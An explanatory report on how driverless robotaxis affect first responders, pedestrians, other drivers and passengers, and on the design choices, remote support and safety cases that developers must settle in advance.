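On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio after a fireworks display, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A remote assistant can suggest a way round a jam, but a car with an empty battery needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic.

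Waymo acted earlier when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at about 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes two stalled cars, one of them blocking a flooded junction. A smaller fleet sends fewer requests and leaves fewer cars to collect. According to Zoox's letter to Markey, the company does something similar in everyday operation. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take robotaxis out of service, add staff or move work to another centre. Reducing the fleet is a sensible way to handle a forecast storm or a busy Saturday, but there is no time to do it before an earthquake.

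California now requires companies to report when their vehicles become immobilised in a traffic lane, including whether several stopped at the same time. A vehicle counts as immobilised only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). This definition would leave out more than 96% of the stops in the December blackout, because those cars eventually drove on by themselves.

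## What do driverless vehicles demand of passengers and other people on the road?

Even when a driverless car's stop ends by itself, it can come at a bad moment. On the day of the San Francisco blackout, the first fire crew reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., two minutes after dispatch, and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. More crews were on their way, so the firefighters had to take time to move the car. They were doing part of a driver's job, though they were neither Waymo's employees nor its customers. Police officers, pedestrians, other drivers and passengers now take on similar tasks, usually in less dramatic circumstances.

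### Emergency scenes in San Francisco

San Francisco fire crews have reported problems with autonomous vehicles since at least June 2022. That month, a crew had laid water-filled hoses across a street when one drove up, stopped completely and then accelerated, according to a San Francisco Fire Department report. Mission Local (2023) found that the department had about 55 reports by August 2023, most of them written since May. The department filed them under "Unusual Occurrence" until June, when it began calling them "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". Some cars had driven through emergency tape or blocked fire station driveways, and police had smashed the windows of others to disable them. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said at a meeting, "It is not our job to babysit their vehicles" (Connecticut Public, 2023).

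The substation case comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the CPUC, partly on behalf of the city's police and fire departments. It describes two more cases from the same day. In one, a disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that dispatchers had sent out at 5:14 p.m. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when somebody would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. In the other, at a fire near Grant Avenue, the city sent the companies an electronic message at 5:32 and again at 5:37 to avoid the area. But a Waymo car blocked one of the fire crews, and the dispatcher who had called about it was still on hold at 5:53.

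The city found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked buses or trams, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

The true number was probably higher, because people handling emergencies don't stop to write up every stalled car. But the city has a stake in the matter, since it wants the state to make companies plan for disasters. It also admits that it can't easily separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. Ordinary drivers delay ambulances too, and the city did not count how often they did that evening.

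### The shooting in Austin

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin that left four people dead, including the gunman, and 15 injured. The car stopped in the middle of a nearby street about eight minutes after the first emergency call, and the ambulance had to find another route. The Texas Tribune's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026) reports that a police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within a minute and a half of arriving. The city's ambulance service told Axios, in *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), that the blockage had no significant impact on patient care.

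A second blockage got less attention and was harder to clear. According to The Austin Chronicle, firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances when four or five Waymo cars stacked up at a junction and held up the ambulances behind them. Firefighters and police officers tried to wave the cars through for several minutes, over several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote assistants. City staff had also expected Waymo to keep its cars out of an area of about 1,000 feet around the shooting, but Waymo was slow to act and closed a much smaller area.

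An officer can drive one car away in 90 seconds, but moving five takes five officers, at a time when the injured need their help more.

Austin has logged 248 incidents with automated vehicles since 2023, including near misses and cars that ignored police directions. The total is a rough guide at best, because the city relies on submitted reports and doesn't verify them. But the police had noticed the problem with gestures long before the shooting. Lieutenant William White told the city council's committees that since July 2023, automated vehicles have been "complying more with traffic signals than they are with the officers".

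### When the officer disappears from view

In November 2026, Waymo recalled its software over this kind of problem. One of its cars had followed an officer's directions at a junction, something then hid the officer from the car for a moment, and a collision followed, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall covers all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet. (The other recall that day concerned closed freeway lanes.)

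When an officer signals a car to stop, the automated driving system (ADS) has to recognise the order, work out whether it was meant for this car or the one beside it, and keep it in memory until the officer gives another signal. A red light is easier for software because it stays lit for as long as it applies, whereas an officer may raise a hand for only two seconds. A human driver who has stopped knows that the order still stands even if a bus passes between the car and the officer.

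Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall. But its fix for school buses did not end the violations, so it is too early to treat the problem with hand signals as solved.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed publicly documented incidents and concluded that automated vehicles lack good ways to recognise human authority and follow spoken or gestured instructions. Situations that require this are rare in the data developers use to train the vehicles' systems. In one case from 2022, San Francisco police pulled over an automated car that was driving at night without headlights. It stopped, moved forward when the officer walked away, and stopped again with its hazard lights on. Because the review collects individual cases, it can identify kinds of failure but not how often they occur.

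### What crews have to learn

Firefighters can shout at a human driver to move, but with a driverless car they must first recognise that nobody is driving and that the car may start moving while people stand in front of it. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's crews then approach the car and try hand signals. If those fail, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it releases the controls, and a firefighter gets in and drives.

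Each step takes a trained person away from the emergency. The last step is also impossible in some vehicles, such as Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel.

Training makes a clear difference, as the officer in the Austin video showed. Crews in Austin practise for stalled driverless vehicles, and San Antonio gave its police and firefighters training and short reference guides before Waymo started carrying passengers. In Dallas, which got the service at about the same time, officials were still working out their procedures in March. Video later showed a Dallas County deputy constable driving an empty Waymo away because it was blocking crews after a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*).

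Waymo offers training in the cities it serves and publishes a guide for the police. But each new company brings a different vehicle, telephone number and way to release the controls. Responders would have much less to learn if all makes shared a common procedure. Texas moved partway toward this in May 2026, when it began requiring companies to have a plan for how responders should deal with their vehicles, although each company still writes its own.

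### California's deadlines

California went further in 2024 by passing AB 1777, which requires companies to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials, fit certain vehicles with a two-way voice link and accept electronic messages directing vehicles to avoid an area. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added detailed rules in April 2026, and the response deadlines took effect in July. The table compares three of the requirements with what happened before they applied. The two-minute deadline comes from KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, and the other two requirements come from the California State Assembly.

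| California's requirement | An earlier case |
|---|---|
| The company answers the emergency line within 30 seconds | In the December blackout, San Francisco's 31 calls took 156 minutes in total, most of it probably on hold |
| The company clears its vehicles from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order | At the Grant Avenue fire, a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city's first message |
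| Responders near a vehicle can reach remote staff through it within 30 seconds | In Austin, crews waved at cars for several minutes before they got help from remote assistants |

The person who answers must also know what is happening around the vehicle, so an answering machine or a general call centre is not enough. Remote assistants must be able to immobilise the vehicle and follow a first responder's instructions.

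Two minutes is a reasonable time to clear an area if the roads are open. At 10 mph a car covers about 536 metres in that time, enough to leave a zone with a radius of 1,000 feet (305 metres). But at a large fire, the car may have to pass fire engines and drive over hoses to get out, and leaving quickly could then do more harm than staying still.

It is hard to tell whether companies now meet the deadlines. The detailed cases above all happened before July. California's new reports on immobilised vehicles must include how long a car was stuck and whether it was blocking an emergency crew but, as the California State Assembly describes them, not how quickly anyone answered the phone. Cities could check this themselves, since San Francisco added up the time on its calls to the minute.

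Officials were evidently not satisfied with the new rules. In July, after Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco's fireworks traffic, the mayor asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies. A city supervisor proposed local fines (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026), and a member of Congress introduced a bill for national standards. In October, Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reported a further rule that penalises companies when a vehicle blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes, compared with the two-minute deadline for clearing an area. The rule would cover a delay like the ambulance's 40 minutes in December, but not a repeat of what happened in Austin.

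Waymo and San Francisco's officials agree on one point, according to SFCTA: companies rely too much on first responders to remove disabled vehicles.

Electronic orders have a big advantage over anything the police can do with ordinary traffic, because no city can message every human driver to avoid two blocks and expect them all to obey within minutes. If companies act on these orders promptly, driverless cars could become the easiest vehicles to keep away from a fire.

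### Crossing in front of an empty seat

Pedestrians have to guess what a car will do, and many believe they do so partly by making eye contact with the driver. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019), by AlAdawy and colleagues at MIT, casts doubt on this. In typical light, more than 90% of people could not tell where a driver was looking from 15 metres away, and could not see the driver at all from 30 metres. A car at 25 mph covers 30 metres in less than three seconds. Most pedestrians will have decided whether to cross before a car is that close, so they must be judging by its speed and whether it is slowing down.

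Eye contact matters mainly at close range and low speed. At a four-way stop or in a car park, a nod or a wave can settle who goes first, and a cyclist next to a lorry may want to know that the driver has looked in the mirror. A driverless car can't nod or wave, but it can make its intention clear by stopping early and well short of the crossing. A person who is used to a wave may still hesitate.

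Before driverless taxis were common, researchers at Stanford tested how people react to a car with no visible driver. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver in a car-seat costume, then drove past people at a pedestrian crossing and a traffic circle. The 67 participants reported seeing no driver, yet most encounters went smoothly. Problems arose when the car moved into the crossing just as somebody was about to step out. The road and the pedestrians were real, but the car was not automated, so the study does not show how well an ADS would have handled these encounters.

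### Signs and lights on the outside

Some designers want to replace the driver's gestures with lights or words on the outside of the vehicle. Most tests of these displays are staged. In one, De Clercq and colleagues (2019) had 28 people in virtual-reality headsets hold down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross in front of an approaching car. When the car was yielding, people felt safe for longer if it had a display. They understood the word "WALK" immediately but had to learn what a moving light bar or a smile meant.

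This benefit depends on the display being right. Kaleefathullah and colleagues gave 60 people 50 crossings each in a simulator that projected a street around them. A display on the car normally lit up when the car was going to yield. Twice, the researchers switched on the display but the car kept going. The first time, 35% of participants walked into the road. They had learned to trust the light and paid less attention to whether the car was slowing down.

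Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2017) used a real van fitted with prototype displays and found much less effect. Most participants thought that driverless vehicles would need a display, but they tended to rely on old habits when they crossed. Headset studies may exaggerate what a display does in the street, because participants have few other things to look at. A word such as "WALK" also instructs people to cross, even though the car cannot ensure that a van in the next lane will stop. A light that only shows that the car is stopping would be safer, and braking visibly early may work nearly as well.

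### Do people take advantage of cars that yield?

Pedestrians may no longer wait for cars that always stop for them. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), urban planner Adam Millard-Ball treated crossing the road as a game of chicken. Someone who steps out in front of a human driver risks that the driver is drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. A car that reliably yields removes that risk, so pedestrians could cross whenever they liked, and automated cars would be slow in busy districts.

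This argument about incentives assumes that pedestrians trust the car to stop, but many don't. In a survey by the University of California, Berkeley, reported by the California State Assembly, only 51% of pedestrians and cyclists in San Francisco trusted automated vehicles. People who aren't sure the car has seen them still have a good reason to wait. This could change as people get used to the cars, but finding out would require counting crossings at the same junctions over several years.

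Deliberate interference is better documented. In 2023, activists discovered that they could immobilise an automated car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Vandals have also attacked cars with people inside. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports an attack that left a passenger helpless and in grave danger. A human driver might reverse out or edge forward through a hostile crowd. An ADS that never drives at people finds it harder to leave, and anyone who knows this can trap the car by standing in front of it. The same caution protects pedestrians every day, so companies can't simply remove it.

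### Why cars get hit from behind

Other drivers have to adjust to automated cars that brake when a human driver would not. The California State Assembly cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. In most such collisions, a human driver hits the automated car from behind.

Two cars travelling at the same speed and braking equally hard need the same distance to stop, but the car behind keeps moving until its driver reacts. At 35 mph, it travels about 23 metres in a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Someone following one second behind has a gap of only 16 metres and will hit the car in front if it brakes hard to a stop. Most drivers who follow this closely avoid a crash because they can see what the driver ahead is reacting to, such as a red light or a queue. They can't anticipate a driverless car braking for a plastic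 bag, or for a pedestrian who was never going to step out.

NHTSA investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking after several rear-end collisions, and closed the case in August 2024 when Cruise recalled its software. The cars were therefore partly responsible. The driver behind is usually legally at fault, but passengers can be hurt regardless of who is to blame.

However, the high percentage doesn't prove that automated cars get hit from behind more often per mile. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance, 30 of them rear-end collisions. If automated cars have the same 30 over that distance but only 22 other crashes, rear-end collisions make up 58% of their total, even though they have about half as many crashes overall. Researchers need crashes per mile by type to tell the two explanations apart. The figures also come from a period when most automated cars in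 California still had a safety driver.

California now requires companies to report hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second at a rate above 5 metres per second squared. The rule covers only vehicles with a testing permit on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so it excludes commercial robotaxis and the slower streets where people are most likely to step off the kerb.

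These nuisances have to be weighed against the injuries that driverless cars avoid. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. An earlier analysis by Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Waymo benefits from favourable numbers, but even if the true reduction is half as large, pedestrians gain far more from it than they lose by not getting a nod from a driver. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, which crash counts would miss.

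### What passengers now do for themselves

Passengers in a driverless taxi must load their own bags, find the right car, shut the door properly and tell somebody if there is a problem. Some riders leave a door open, which prevents the car from driving off, and operating companies have resorted to paying nearby gig workers to close it (Carlson and Lung, 2026, *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls*). Powered doors would remove this task and would probably be cheaper in the long run than paying people to close them.

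Reporting danger is more demanding. On 4 July 2026, a Waymo car with passengers inside drove over a lit firework, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). No one was hurt. A passenger who sees such a hazard coming can shout to a human driver, who will brake at once. California has required a two-way link between passengers and remote staff since 2018. The link is useful for reporting a lost phone or a wrong drop-off point, but by the time a passenger has reached a support worker and explained a hazard a few seconds ahead, the car has passed it. Passengers therefore have no real supervisory role, and it would be unfair to blame them for failing to intervene.

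When the danger is outside the car, as in the vandalism case, asking the car to pull over may increase it. The passenger needs the car to drive away or the police to come, and depends on a remote worker to understand which is needed.

### Riders who fall asleep

In 2025, Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo on his way home in Los Angeles. After the six-minute trip ended, a remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers and finally called 911. He woke to find firefighters opening the door, almost an hour after the trip had ended.

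Carlson and Lung report that Austin's emergency services use the term "sleepers" for calls about unresponsive passengers in driverless cars. They had 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. A taxi driver would shout or shake the passenger's shoulder. A remote assistant can talk through the speakers and look at the cabin camera, but if the passenger still doesn't respond, company rules often require a call to 911. The crew then has to assume a medical emergency, because a person who is drunk and asleep looks much like one who has overdosed or had a stroke.

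The alternatives to calling an ambulance for a rider who doesn't wake up also have drawbacks. If the assistant waits longer before calling, more riders will wake up by themselves, but the rare person who is seriously ill will lose time that matters. A company could instead send an employee to knock on the window, which would spare the fire service most of these visits if somebody can get there within a few minutes. Louder alarms or a vibrating seat would be worth trying first. One advantage of the cars is that a rider who is too drunk to wake up is in the back of a taxi and not driving their own car.

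Checking on passengers requires watching them. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes how Waymo disabled a car and alerted the police to two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking alcohol and firing toy guns from it. A taxi driver might well have done the same. But passengers can see when a taxi driver is paying attention to them, whereas they may not know when somebody is watching through a camera. A company can protect privacy by giving its remote assistants no view of the cabin, as Motional does, but someone else would then have to check on a sleeping rider.

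### Riders who need a hand

Driverless taxis can greatly help people who can't drive. A blind person can go out late at night without asking a friend for a lift, and there is no driver to refuse a guide dog, as some taxi drivers do. Many people also like having the car to themselves. In the Berkeley survey, 72.5% of riders trusted the vehicles' safety, compared with 51% of pedestrians and cyclists and 47% of other drivers. However, people who distrust the cars are less likely to ride in them.

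Passengers get these benefits only if they can reach the car and get in. Tandon and colleagues give the example of a car that parks next to a dropped kerb for a wheelchair user but doesn't detect that construction equipment is blocking the ramp. A human driver would see the problem, or hear about it from the passenger, and roll forward ten metres. Without a driver, the car has to accept this request by voice, or a remote worker has to pass it on. A blind passenger may need a sound or vibration to find the door, and someone with a cognitive disability may need simpler instructions than the usual app provides.

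Software can replace much of a driver's help, but some of that help is physical. A person who uses a wheelchair may need someone to lower a ramp and fasten the straps, and a frail passenger may need an arm to lean on between the front door and the kerb. Unless the company builds an automatic ramp or sends an attendant, the passenger has to bring a helper or call a taxi with a driver.

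## What must designers settle in advance that a driver used to settle on the spot?

A taxi driver helping a frail passenger to the kerb might make an unplanned stop in a bus bay for a minute and move on when a bus appears. Engineers designing a driverless taxi have to decide months earlier whether the car may ever stop there and what should make it leave. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that drivers make such trade-offs by intuition, case by case, while developers have to encode them for all their vehicles.

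Changing how cautious the software is affects thousands of streets at once. Waymo's cars drove very cautiously for years. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, describes a rider who once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. Waymo has since tried to make its cars what its product manager Chris Ludwick calls "confidently assertive", because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. The same rider now thinks they drive as well as an Uber driver. A pedestrian disliked it when a car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. Riders and the drivers queuing behind gain most from a bolder setting, while pedestrians bear much of the risk.

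### A van beside a solid line

Suppose a driverless taxi comes up behind a double-parked delivery van on a two-way street with a solid centre line. Drivers are not supposed to cross the line, but they are not supposed to obstruct traffic either. Ludwick gives nearly the same example, and says Waymo's cars now go round the van as a human driver would. The table shows the main options.

| Option | What can go wrong | Who bears the risk |
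|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | A queue builds up, and impatient drivers swing out round both vehicles | Drivers behind, oncoming traffic, anyone waiting for an ambulance stuck in the queue |
| Cross the line | The van hides an oncoming cyclist, or its driver steps out in front of the taxi | The cyclist, the van driver, the passenger |
| Ask a remote assistant | The answer is slow, or the assistant approves the pass when the road isn't clear | The same people as for waiting or crossing |
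| Turn round and take another street | The taxi has to manoeuvre with traffic behind it | Cyclists and pedestrians nearby; the passenger loses time |

Crossing into the other lane is the quickest option and needs the most care. If the taxi travels 30 metres in that lane at 15 mph, it will be there for about 4.5 seconds. An oncoming car at 30 mph covers 60 metres in that time, so the taxi needs at least 90 metres of clear road, plus a margin, before it pulls out. A human driver judges this distance by eye and may accept less when running late, but a designer has to set it in advance and decide what the taxi does when the van hides half of those 90 metres.

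Engineers can write such exceptions into the software. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods, describes a framework by Manas and Paschke whose basic rule forbids crossing a solid line. A further layer permits crossing to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". Somebody still has to define "stalled" and "caution" in terms that sensors can measure. If the definition of "stalled" is too loose, the taxi may overtake a queue at a red light.

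The same survey covers work by Censi and colleagues, who rank the rules so that a car may break a traffic law to obey a more important ethical rule and its developers can explain why. But a strict ranking doesn't solve the problem of the van. If avoiding even a tiny risk of a crash always outranks keeping traffic moving, the taxi may wait all afternoon, because waiting is usually a little safer for it. Somebody has to decide how much extra risk is acceptable to clear the street.

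Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry. The researchers asked about an automated car with a hurried passenger that catches up with a slow cyclist on a road with double yellow lines and an empty opposite lane. The experts consistently put safety first but seemed flexible about the law. They all study or build automated vehicles, and the researchers found them through their own contacts and referrals, so their answers are weak evidence of what oncoming drivers would accept.

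Designers who allow a car to break a traffic rule must also decide when it should stop doing so. In April 2024, a Waymo car carrying a passenger crossed the double yellow line on a San Francisco street to pass a group of people on electric scooters and unicycles, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Waymo explained that the car had recognised a risk that one of the riders had fallen. According to heise online's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic*, the company admitted that the car stayed in the oncoming lane "longer than necessary". A video shows it driving there for almost two blocks while several vehicles come towards it. A sensible driver who can't get past drops back, and designers have to make sure the car can do the same.

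*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests of 20 automated vehicles on real roads with simulated traffic added. In these tests, 85% of the systems illegally crossed or straddled lane markings. The violations ranged from crossing double yellow lines to straddling dashed ones for long stretches, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a system makes a sensible exception. More than half of the systems also failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings. The researchers suspect that many systems represent these road users mainly as objects to avoid, without recording who has right of way.

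*Mind the Gaps* (2025) notes that a human driver may also consider the chance of being caught and the size of the fine. Software that made the same calculation would be hard to defend. A driver who breaks a rule to prevent something worse can plead necessity afterwards, but a company has to write down its reasons beforehand, and a court may later read them.

The taxi can pass part of the decision to a remote assistant. Waymo (2024) explains that its remote staff can rewind the camera footage, which might show the van's driver walking off with a parcel. Wolf and colleagues treat permission to cross a solid line as a temporary extension of the operational design domain, during which the remote worker has to keep watching. German law requires the vehicle's registered keeper to store the number and times of authorised alternative manoeuvres, according to the Library of Congress (2021). Designers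 still choose how long the taxi waits before asking for help. If it asks after five seconds, it will bother staff about vans that are about to leave, but by two minutes a queue will have formed behind it.

### Where a stop is dangerous

When an ADS cannot continue safely, it usually stops, and in many cases this is right. A stationary car can't run into anybody, and stopping gives the software or a remote assistant time to work out what is going on. If a sensor fails on a quiet street, pulling in at the kerb is plainly better than driving on without it. But as Tandon and colleagues point out, this approach assumes that everybody else can adapt to a stationary vehicle.

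A car that stops in a live freeway lane becomes an obstacle that other drivers often can't avoid, because they are approaching at 65 mph and have to notice in time that it isn't moving. In the San Antonio crash, neither the Ford nor its driver reacted to the stationary Honda. On rail tracks, the danger comes from a train, which can't steer round the car and may need hundreds of metres to stop. When a taxi stops beside a fire station, it and its passenger may be safe, but the risk falls on someone in a burning building a mile away whom the car's sensors can't detect.

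Some of these places are easy to plan for. Fire station driveways and level crossings don't move, so engineers can mark them on the map as places never to stop. At a crossing, the taxi should wait until there is room on the far side, and if it develops a fault on the tracks, it should clear them before stopping. On a freeway, it needs enough sensing and steering left after a fault to reach the shoulder. The map can't include fire hoses and police tape, because they appear without notice.

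SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition requires a stable stop but doesn't specify where. Smith has pushed for years to add a minimum standard that a stop would have to meet to count. Brettin and colleagues argue that a vehicle that brakes without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends up somewhere safe by chance. They cite British guidance that braking straight ahead, without steering out of the way, will often be risky. A strict minimum also has a drawback, because a car that must reach a better place has to keep driving with whatever is wrong with it.

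The control-centre framework by Wolf and colleagues begins after the vehicle has stopped. The vehicle automatically contacts a remote worker, who can clear it to continue, define another manoeuvre, or shut the system down and send somebody to collect the vehicle. The framework assumes that the vehicle always stops safely in a suitable place, which is the hardest part for designers to guarantee.

### Eleven cases in *When Stopping Fails*

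In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon and colleagues looked at past incidents to see what designers had missed. They collected cases from news reports, city filings and a California legislative hearing, then classified each by whether it showed a weakness in perception, planning or control, the three stages of an ADS's work. Of the 11 entries in their table, seven involve control, six planning and five perception, with most entries counted in two categories.

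Some entries describe robotaxis that stopped in travel lanes and blocked buses and trams. One describes about ten that stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach. In Austin, several cars pulled over in severe weather, as they were meant to, but partially blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

Tandon and colleagues call their list of 11 cases incomplete but say they aimed for a representative sample. That is hard to achieve with so few cases, and they don't explain how they chose them. Five come from the same hearing, and another concerns a food delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine.

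Press reports add another bias, because a car that stops neatly at the kerb when a sensor fails doesn't make the news. Reporters also rarely learn the technical cause. The paper attributes the North Beach stoppage to control, but from the street a control fault looks the same as a lost connection. According to the text, a sudden stop made matters worse for a pedestrian pinned under a tyre. According to the table, in what appears to be the same case, the car moved and dragged the pedestrian. A designer would draw nearly opposite lessons from the two versions.

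Tandon and colleagues cite an image-recognition system that correctly identified traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. At that rate, if an officer signals to 200 cars in an evening, about six will misread the gesture. The tests also used a limited set of gestures in controlled conditions, without smoke or a passing bus. Tandon and colleagues want the perception software to produce one confidence estimate for its reading of the gesture and another for whether the person has the authority to give it. Designers could then require more confidence before the car obeys a wave to go than before it obeys a raised hand, since stopping by mistake usually does less harm.

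Spoken instructions are harder. Researchers have paired sentences with street scenes to train models that find the object a speaker means or plan a path to match. This work has so far used simulated or constrained settings, and real instructions can be incomplete or contradictory. Tandon and colleagues suggest that a car should check whether an instruction is feasible, lawful and safe before following it. That suits a passenger who wants to get out at the next corner, but a firefighter may need the car to cross a solid line or pass a red light. Designers therefore also have to decide who can suspend the ordinary rules, and how to stop someone posing as an emergency worker from doing so.

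### Advice or remote driving?

A company must also decide in advance what kind of remote help its vehicles will get. In *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, Hans and Walter (2025) argue that companies tend to pick whichever system is easier to build. They recommend going through the operational design domain to find where the ADS will need help. Their example is a driverless truck that runs between depots, mostly on highways but with a short stretch of local streets at each end. The table gives their main conclusions.

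| Condition in the domain | Better form of support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long stretches without lane markings | Remote driving | Advice can resolve one spot, but not several miles |
| Weigh and toll stations | Remote assistance | The procedure is predictable, and somebody only has to interpret the staff's instructions |
| Roadworks and crash scenes | Remote driving | A person can understand the changed layout and drive through it |
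| Sudden moves by other road users | Neither | There is too little time to hand over |
| Poor visibility | Remote driving | A person can better interpret hidden markings or snow-covered signals |
| Forecast bad weather | Remote assistance | The truck needs a new route, not a driver |
| Weak mobile coverage | Remote assistance | A short delay matters less when the truck is standing still |

The conclusion about sudden moves matters most for safety, because neither form of remote support can make up for an ADS that reacts badly to other road users. The case for remote driving is weaker. Hans and Walter reached their conclusions by reasoning, without a trial, and Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving. They also assume that advice works only once the vehicle has stopped, but a Waymo car may keep moving while it waits for an answer. Aurora, one of the trucking companies they name as examples,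 has ruled out remote driving.

By the same reasoning, the taxi behind the van needs only advice, because the problem is short and the taxi is stationary. A mile of unmarked roadworks would be a better case for remote driving.

### If the connection drops

Brettin and colleagues describe a vehicle that reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain. A remote worker starts to guide it through, but the connection fails halfway, so the ADS has to stop the vehicle safely in conditions its engineers didn't design it for. Backup connections make such a failure less likely but can't rule it out, because the company doesn't control the mobile masts or how many other people are using them.

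They propose to allow remote support only where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without any connection. A separate on-board emergency system, built only for this purpose, could do this. In one of their examples, an ADS can handle a highway only in dry weather, while remote support and the emergency system can also handle rain but not snow. An authority might then permit the vehicle on that highway in summer but not in winter.

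This would limit a common selling point of remote support, that people can take over wherever the software can't cope. The emergency system would also be hard to build. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that it would itself be at level 4, since nobody is there to take over from it. Stopping in a construction site should be easier than driving through one, but they have not built or tested such a system.

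An older proposal is to keep a corridor clear in front of a remotely driven vehicle so that it can always brake to a stop, even if it loses its connection. If the vehicle takes half a second to detect the loss and then slows by 4 metres per second every second, it needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 73 metres from 80 km/h. The corridor protects whatever is in front, but a lorry following too closely could still hit the vehicle from behind.

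The connection could fail while the taxi is beside the van, and stopping there would leave the taxi facing oncoming traffic. The taxi should therefore leave its lane only if it can finish the pass or back out without help.

### Building a safety case

To show that such decisions are good enough, a company writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) explains that developers used to collect the documents that standards call for, but for an ADS they must also argue how the evidence shows that the system is safe. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, separate arguments about the product from arguments about its development and about compliance with standards and laws. Developers must also describe the context in which the argument holds and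 show that the reasoning is sound.

A safety case can start from a hazard, such as a remote assistant approving a pass round the van when an oncoming vehicle is too close. The company might claim that passing a vehicle on a remote assistant's advice creates no unreasonable risk on streets with a 30 mph limit, and break this into smaller claims it can test. The following chain is invented and much shorter than a real one.

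| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants rarely approve a pass when the road isn't clear | They are trained for this question and can rewind the video | Error rates on scenes with known answers, mixed into ordinary shifts |
| The ADS refuses a pass that it can't see to be safe | It needs 90 metres of visible clear road plus a margin, whatever the assistant answers | Track tests and simulations with hidden cars, bicycles and motorcycles |
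| The taxi can finish or abandon the pass alone | It plans both paths before it leaves its lane | Tests that cut the connection at different points of the pass |

Human error is most obvious in the first row, but it can have several sources. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) sorts hazards into those from the data link, the screens and controls, and the human operator. An assistant might approve a dangerous pass because the picture arrived late, because the display hid a motorcyclist, or because they misjudged the gap. The log may show the same wrong click in all three cases, but each cause needs different evidence and a different remedy.

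The next step is to estimate how often an error would lead to danger. Suppose, using made-up figures, that taxis ask about 100,000 vans a year, and an oncoming vehicle is too close in 5,000 of those cases. If assistants wrongly approve 2% of the 5,000, they make 100 dangerous approvals. If the ADS refuses 99% of these, one gets through. But if low sun or something else that misleads the assistant also misleads the ADS in ten of the 100 cases, about 11 get through. The company therefore has to test whether the two checks fail together, as well as how often each fails alone. It also has to measure the assistants' error rate under realistic conditions, because a rate from rested staff on a quiet morning may not hold in the eleventh hour of a shift, or on an evening like the San Francisco blackout.

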